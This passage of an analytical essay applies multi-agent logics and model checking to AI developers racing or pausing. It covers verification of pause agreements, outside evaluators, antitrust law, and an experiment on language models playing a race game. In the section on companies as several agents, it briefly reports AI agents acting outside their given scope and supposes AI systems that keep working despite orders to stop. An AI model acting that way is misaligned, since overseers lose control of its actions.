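Aruta and colleagues built a collection of 4,211 problems and report results for 1,411 of them. The procedure gave the right outcome in 92 per cent of cases, with 41 "false positives" and 72 "false negatives". A false positive here is a proposal that VITAMIN rejected, so no faulty strategy was accepted. The figures leave out 51 further cases in which the language model's answer was cut off at the length limit. Counting those as failures lowers the success rate to about 89 per cent.

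A strategy that VITAMIN accepts proves that the coalition can achieve its goal. Failure to find one doesn't prove that the coalition can't, so the procedure also runs an ordinary ATL check, which ignores the limit on size. If this check finds no winning strategy of any size, the coalition has no short one either. If a winning strategy does exist, either the language model missed a short one or every winning strategy is longer than the limit k, and only an exhaustive search can determine which. Aruta and colleagues label such cases false negatives when the language model proposes nothing valid, so some of the 72 false negatives may have been correct.

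The same caution applies to the comparison of running times. NatSTV, an existing tool that searches exhaustively, took 0.8 seconds on a model with 6 states and 312.5 seconds on one with 12, and did not finish with 14. The new procedure took about 70 seconds with 6 states and 200 seconds with 50 states, a coalition of 11 agents and a limit of k = 100. However, an exhaustive search that finishes can also prove that no strategy exists. A high limit makes the two tasks differ more, because the exhaustive tool has more lists to try, while the language model may still succeed with a short one.

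For a pause agreement, this method would be better at finding loopholes than at ruling them out. Suppose we ask whether lab A can break the agreement without lab B finding out. If the language model proposes a way and the checker confirms it, the agreement has a flaw, but the agreement may still have one if the language model finds nothing. The rules in this study depend on the actual state, whereas a model with private test results would need rules that depend only on what each lab knows.

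### The size of a race model

To estimate what a more realistic race would require, suppose that there may or may not be danger, and that the model records four things about each lab:

- its capability, on one of 5 levels;
- the strength of the private evidence of danger it received at the start, on one of 3 levels;
- its last move, which was to advance or to pause, and which its rivals cannot see yet;
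- whether it has seen a rival break the pause.

Each lab then has 5 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 60 possible conditions, and a model of n labs has up to 2 × 60ⁿ states. In each round every lab can advance or pause, so up to 2ⁿ transitions leave each state. If a lab sees its own condition and the last published capability of each rival, it can distinguish up to 60 × 5ⁿ⁻¹ situations.

| Labs | States | Transitions | Situations one lab can distinguish |
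|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7,200 | 28,800 | 300 |
| 3 | 432,000 | 3.5 million | 1,500 |
| 4 | 25.9 million | 415 million | 7,500 |
| 5 | 1.56 billion | 49.8 billion | 37,500 |

These are upper limits, because some combinations cannot occur. For instance, a lab still at the lowest level cannot just have advanced.

A race with four labs has fewer states and transitions than the largest network of AI modules that STV checked. A race with five labs has about 17 times as many states as that network and 80 times as many transitions. If the running time grew in proportion to the number of transitions, checking one formula would take about 24 days. Storing each transition's destination would take about 400 gigabytes at 8 bytes each. Adding one more yes-or-no fact about each of the five labs would multiply the number of states by 2⁵ = 32.

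Even the two-lab race is too large for a program that tries every strategy. A lab that can distinguish 300 situations has 2³⁰⁰ memoryless strategies, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The checker has to use either approximations like those in STV, which may not settle the question, or a search that discards most strategies without examining them.

These figures also leave out payoffs and the probability of danger. PRISM-games can handle both but assumes labs see the whole state. STV can handle private evidence, but its formulas concern what labs can achieve, not what they expect to gain. MCMAS-SLK can compare payoffs that the modeller attaches to states as labels, but it cannot weigh them by probability. With these tools, a modeller would have to simplify either what the labs know or what they want.

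## Does a real AI company fit the agent that these logics assume?

Even with a faster model checker, the results would apply only to the agents, actions and observations that the modeller put into the graph. An agent in these graphs sees exactly what its relation allows, knows the rules of the game, can follow a strategy of any complexity, has a single will, and may coordinate with anyone. No AI company fits this description. Some of the differences are easy to model, while others require much more computation or facts that outsiders do not have.

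### What one developer can see of another

Once the labs in the two-lab model have chosen, B sees for certain whether A has paused. A real rival might announce a pause and keep training. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, separate two tasks for anyone who checks an agreement: verifying that the declared uses of AI chips follow the rules, and verifying that there are no undeclared uses. A small extension of the model shows why B needs both. Suppose A says that it has paused, and that one of three states is actual:

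- p: A has paused everywhere.
- f: A is training in a known data centre but reports the work as something else.
- h: A is training in a hidden data centre.

| What B can check | States that still look the same to B | K_B paused_A at p |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | p, f and h | false |
| declared uses | p and h | false |
| hidden chips | p and f | false |
| both | none | true |

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent "layers" of verification. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) adds physical inspections. Both works mainly concern agreements between states, but the same mechanisms could apply to companies. Each mechanism would remove some of B's links and leave others.

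| Mechanism | What B could detect | What B could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| security features built into chips | activity that differs from what A declared | work on chips without secure features |
| network taps between chips | data traffic that does not fit the declared work | work on chips without a tap |
| sensors, such as power meters | computing that exceeds the declared total | code and data designed to fool the check |
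| whistleblowers | breaches that staff report | breaches by staff who stay loyal |
| interviews with staff | inconsistent accounts | successful lies |
| national intelligence | whatever an agency discovers | whatever A conceals well enough |
| inspectors and cameras | declared chips that leave a data centre | the work that the chips do |

With whistleblowers alone, B might come to know of a breach but could never know that A has complied, because a breach that nobody reports looks the same to B as compliance. Combining several imperfect checks would not give B that knowledge either. If six independent checks each missed a breach half the time, all six would miss it only once in 64 cases, yet K_B paused_A would still be false. A modeller needs probabilities to represent how much the extra checks help.

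One of Scher and Thiergart's proposals does not belong in the table because it changes what A can do rather than what B can see. It limits data flow in and out of a group of chips, so that they can still run a finished model but cannot efficiently take part in a large training run. In the two-lab model, this would remove A's option to continue on those chips.

Baker and colleagues want verification to protect each side's models, data and code. B's new relation should therefore separate states where A complies from states where A doesn't, but still link states that differ only in A's trade secrets. Such a check would suit developers who want to prove that they have paused but not reveal who is ahead.

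A model of the present should leave most of B's links in place. Baker and colleagues expect that rivals could get round mechanisms based on chips and sensors until much more research is done, although whistleblower programmes and interviews need little preparation. Scher and Thiergart likewise report that most approaches need years of development, but argue that physical access could often replace the missing technology. Both focus on very large computing projects. Baker and colleagues define these as projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, so a smaller breach could go undetected even if every layer worked.

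### If B can verify A's warning

Checking a warning is a different problem from checking a pause. In the two-lab model, B doubts A's warnings because A would gain if B believed a false one. If B can test for danger itself, the links that disappear depend on when the test happens and what triggers it.

| When B can test | Links that disappear | Result |
|---|---|---|
| before the labs choose | d–n, and the four links between outcomes if B remembers the test | K_B danger is true at d, so B can pause exactly when there is danger |
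| only after they choose | the four links between outcomes | B can learn that A's warning was false, but too late to change its own choice |
| only when A sends a warning | the link between a true warning and a false one | B knows of the danger after a true warning, but cannot tell an honest "clear" from a concealed danger |

A late test is still useful because it provides the evidence needed to fine A for a false alarm. The gap in the last row matters less under the original payoffs, because they give A a reason to reveal any danger it can prove. In a prisoner's dilemma, A would have no such reason, since both labs would continue anyway. The labs could also close the gap by agreeing that A will always send a warning, whatever it has found, so that B always runs the test. In practice, this would be a standing right of inspection.

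### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposes outside evaluators, whom we can represent as a further agent, E, with its own relation. If E sees A's evidence, K_E danger is true at d. K_B danger remains false until E tells B or publishes a finding that B trusts.

What E may publish therefore matters as much as what it sees. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over evaluators' publications because they feared leaking trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that by 15 October, six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had offices at Anthropic and access to its internal systems.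 They did not have access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic could not veto METR's findings but could require narrow redactions, which METR could question in public.

That right to object changes B's relation by letting B tell a censored report from a complete one, which it could not do if METR had to keep quiet about redactions. B still cannot tell whether the missing passage concerned a danger or a harmless trade secret.

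OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, including METR and Apollo Research. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues they fall short of the access Altman had promised. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

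METR is now an evaluator at both companies, but it may count as two agents instead of one. The companies and evaluators have discussed a rule against anyone embedded at one lab working at another at the same time. Under such a rule, METR's team at each lab would be a separate agent. The two teams might have distributed knowledge of dangers at both labs, though neither team alone would know about all of them.

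Evaluators could also help B learn A's strategy. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as writing that evaluators can check whether a company follows the practices it claims to. If A has published the careful rule and the evaluators confirm that A follows it, B can infer danger from a pause. But the evaluators can observe only how A responds to situations that arise, not what it would do after a test result it has never had.

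### Actions and rivals that nobody has listed

Logical omniscience makes the graph common knowledge among the agents in these logics. B may be unsure whether A has paused, but it knows how many labs there are and everything each can do. Real developers may not know that a rival exists or that the rival can train in secret.

Logics of awareness, which Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern introduced in the 1980s, relax this assumption. In a simple version, each agent has a list of atomic propositions it is aware of. The agent *explicitly knows* φ if K φ is true and every atomic proposition in φ is on its list. Suppose *hidden_A* means that A is training in secret, and B has never thought of this. B then does not explicitly know whether hidden_A is true. It also does not explicitly know that it lacks this knowledge, because that statement contains hidden_A too. The fourth S5 property therefore fails,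 as it should for a developer that has overlooked a possibility.

Overlooking an action can lead to a wrong conclusion about an agreement. The following formula means that if A does not pause, B will know:

⟨⟨∅⟩⟩X (¬paused_A → K_B ¬paused_A)

It is true at d in the two-lab model and becomes false if A can also continue in secret. A developer that left this option out of its graph would conclude that it could catch any breach.

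A modeller who can name the doubtful assumptions can use a program to check the same property in several candidate models. The table varies two of these assumptions. The proposition *exposed* is now true if any lab has continued under danger.

| Candidate model | A and B can avoid the hazard: ⟨⟨A,B⟩⟩X ¬exposed | B will know if A does not pause |
|---|---|---|
| two labs, no secret option | true | true |
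| two labs, secret option for A | true | false |
| three labs, no secret option | false | true |
| three labs, secret option for A | false | false |

The results show which conclusions depend on which assumptions. Each doubtful assumption doubles the number of candidate models, so ten such assumptions give 1,024.

We can also join the candidate models into one large model and link the states across them that an agent cannot tell apart. This turns uncertainty about the rules into ordinary uncertainty about the state. The formula K_B ⟨⟨A,B⟩⟩X ¬exposed is then true only if A and B can avoid the hazard in every candidate that B cannot rule out. (In candidates without the third lab, the lab remains in the graph as an agent whose only action has no effect.) But the large model is also common knowledge, and it still omits any possibility that its author did not think of.

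### How people and language models play a race

Equilibrium analysis assumes that each player chooses a best reply to the others. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of how players behave in a simple AI race. In each round, two players simultaneously choose safe or unsafe development. An unsafe choice advances a player by 1.5 steps instead of 1 and also earns more in that round. The race lasts at least five rounds, with a 0.2 probability of ending after the fifth and each later round. The player ahead at the end wins a prize of 100, or both share it if they are level. But a winner may lose everything it has earned, with a probability that rises with its share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

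Suppose the race lasts nine rounds, which is the average, the maximum risk is 90 per cent, and the rival always plays safe. A player who also always plays safe gets 1 in each round and half the prize, for a total of 59. A player who makes one unsafe choice gets 10.4 from the rounds and the whole prize, but has a 10 per cent chance of losing everything, so the expected total is about 99. A player who is always unsafe can expect only 12. Two players who play safe whatever happens are therefore not in equilibrium, even at the highest risk, because each could gain by making one unsafe choice. Restraint in equilibrium is possible only if players face the threat of a response to unsafe choices.

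Pham and colleagues compared 420 sequences of play by seven language models with 340 by human players from an earlier experiment.

| Players | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Human players | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73–83% |

The human players also varied more than Claude Opus 5, a difference that the averages don't show. Pham and colleagues grouped similar sequences into eleven patterns of play. The human players between them used all eleven, whereas every sequence by Claude Opus 5 fit one of two.

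Pham and colleagues also report a benchmark from evolutionary game theory, which predicts how common each of four simple strategies becomes in a population where successful strategies spread. At its main setting, the benchmark predicts 99 per cent unsafe play at low risk, 98 per cent at medium risk and 2 per cent at high risk. A small Qwen model never played unsafe at any risk level when the game was presented as a technology race. They do not call this a failed test of equilibrium, because the benchmark describes a population over time, while the experiment samples the choices of a prompted model.

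For the two-lab model, the variation in behaviour matters more than the failure to match a benchmark. If the danger is common knowledge, a lab does better by pausing only if its rival pauses with a probability above one half. Continuing would therefore be better against a rival that took the risky option as often as the human players did, while pausing would be better against one that took it as often as Claude Opus 5 did. The games are too different for this to be a forecast, but it shows that checking all equilibria can fail to show what a sensible lab would do against its actual rival.

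Some of the models may not have understood the game well enough to optimise. In a separate test, the Qwen model recalled 97 per cent of the rules but correctly updated the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 per cent. Telling models to adopt the most risk-seeking persona instead of the most cautious one also changed their play, raising the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points.

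Pham and colleagues call their findings exploratory. Their game has no shared catastrophe, regulation or communication, and neither volunteers nor language models make decisions the way a company does. The experiment is better evidence against assuming one standard kind of player than for any particular account of AI developers.

### Rules simple enough to follow

ATL allows strategies that no organisation could carry out. Aruta, Improta and colleagues (2025), in *When Natural Strategies Meet Fuzziness and Resource-Bounded Actions*, restrict agents to natural strategies, the lists of rules described earlier. The last condition is always ⊤, so that some action is available in every case. A's careful rule has two lines:

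1. If danger, pause.
2. If ⊤, continue.

The size of a strategy is the total number of symbols in its conditions, here two. If the limit were one, A's only options would be to always pause or always continue, and the labs could not respond correctly to both d and n. When agents have memory, the conditions can describe patterns in past states, such as "B has broken the pause at some time".

Aruta and colleagues add a budget that the agents cannot refill. In the earlier example, the safe stop takes two rounds of joint pausing. If each lab has three units, and each round of pausing uses one unit while continuing uses none, the labs can complete the stop and keep it in place for one more round, but then they have to continue. No budget, however large, lets them keep the stop in place forever, although ⟨⟨A,B⟩⟩G stopped is true at state 2 in ordinary ATL.

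Propositions in this logic can also be partly true, with a value between 0 and 1. This represents a slowdown better than treating a company as either pausing or continuing. If "A has slowed down" has the value 0.7 and "B has slowed down" has the value 0.4, then "both have slowed down" has the lower value, 0.4.

For strategies without memory, checking takes polynomial time if the limits on size and budget are fixed, and is Δ₂P-complete if they can vary. For strategies with memory, checking is in PSPACE. These results apply to agents that see the whole state. The measure of size also has a weakness when the agent is a company, because "danger" counts as a single symbol even if finding out whether it is true takes months of tests and arguments.

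### One company, several agents

The two-lab model treats A as one agent with one set of observations and one payoff. But a company has a board, managers, staff and investors, and is subject to a government, and all of these can want different things. Many staff took a public position of their own by signing *Pacing the Frontier*. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing for potentially record-breaking public offerings, and that the White House did not want the United States to lose its lead over China. The model may also need to treat a company's AI systems as separate agents. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, published by Tom's Guide, describes cases in 2026 where developers' own AI agents acted outside the scope they had been given.

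Suppose we replace A with its management M and its staff S. What each of them can do depends on how the company works.

| Formula at d | Development needs both M and S | Either can keep development going alone |
|---|---|---|
| ⟨⟨M⟩⟩X paused_A | true | false |
| ⟨⟨S⟩⟩X paused_A | true | false |
| ⟨⟨M,S⟩⟩X paused_A | true | true |
| ⟨⟨M⟩⟩X ¬paused_A | false | true |

In the original model, A could pause, but in the last column it can do so only if management and staff act together. The same column would apply if S stood for AI systems that could keep working despite orders to stop.

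Splitting the company into staff and management also divides its knowledge. If the staff have seen the evidence of danger and management has not, the two have distributed knowledge of the danger, but K_M danger is false. Like B, management then cannot follow the careful rule, because it cannot tell d from n without a reliable report from inside the company.

A group may not even have a consistent order of preference. Suppose three directors vote on whether to pause, slow down or continue:

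- One prefers pausing to slowing down, and slowing down to continuing.
- Another prefers slowing down to continuing, and continuing to pausing.
- The third prefers continuing to pausing, and pausing to slowing down.

A majority then prefers pausing to slowing down, slowing down to continuing, and continuing to pausing. No set of payoffs for the company as a whole can represent this cycle, so the outcome depends on the order in which the board votes.

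The extra detail makes state explosion worse. The race model with two labs had up to 7,200 states and 28,800 transitions. Suppose each lab has a board, staff and investors, and the model includes two yes-or-no facts about each of these groups: whether it has seen the evidence, and whether it supports a pause. This multiplies the states by 64 for each lab, to a maximum of about 29 million. If each of the six agents chooses between two actions, there are up to 1.9 billion transitions, three times as many as in the largest network of AI modules that STV checked. With three labs, there are up to 113 billion states.

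It is therefore worth testing whether a single agent is a good enough model of the company. If management has all the relevant evidence and can make the company either pause or continue, as it chooses, then treating the company as one agent loses little when the question is what the company can do.

### Agreements that the law may forbid

The formula ⟨⟨A,B⟩⟩X ¬exposed assumes that the labs are allowed to choose their actions together. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could see a pact to slow AI development as a restriction of output. If restricting output were its only purpose, the pact would be illegal regardless of any safety benefits. The firm thinks a court would view an agreement to invest jointly in safety research, with each company setting its own timetable,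 very differently.

We can better model this law by adding an earlier round in which the labs can agree to pause, at the risk of a fine. If the expected fine for each lab is f, an agreed pause under danger gives each lab 3 − f, compared with 1 if both continue, so the agreement is worth making only if f is less than 2. Removing either lab's option to pause would misrepresent the law, because each lab remains free to pause independently. We also can't delete only the combination in which both pause, because a concurrent game structure needs a next state for every combination of available actions.

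Antitrust law matters most in a prisoner's dilemma, where the labs will not both pause without a binding agreement. Under the original payoffs, it is an equilibrium for two labs that know of the danger to pause independently. They might only need to share evidence, which the authorities treat more leniently than sharing plans. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cites a 2014 policy statement in which US enforcers said that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to cause antitrust problems. That statement does not necessarily cover agreements about the pace of development or the timing of releases. Lab A may therefore have more legal freedom to tell the other lab that there is danger than to say it will pause if the other lab does.

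The scope of the prohibition is still disputed. Amodei asked for a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (The Indian Express) quotes Andrew Ferguson, the head of the Federal Trade Commission, as saying that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both regulation and an exemption. It also reports that OpenAI's chief lobbyist saw no need for a waiver just to talk about safety. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by 7 October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

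Lawyers disagree as well. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* cites David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, who argues that the law protects agreements to prevent a catastrophe. The article also reports that the European Commission fined carmakers about a billion dollars for agreeing not to go beyond the legal requirements on emissions. Until a court or a regulator decides, a modeller can check one candidate model with the penalty and one without.

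Amodei's essay suggests government mediation as an alternative to a waiver. This would add an agent to the model. The government could act as the mediator in a correlated equilibrium and recommend a pause to each lab separately, so neither would have to promise its rival anything.
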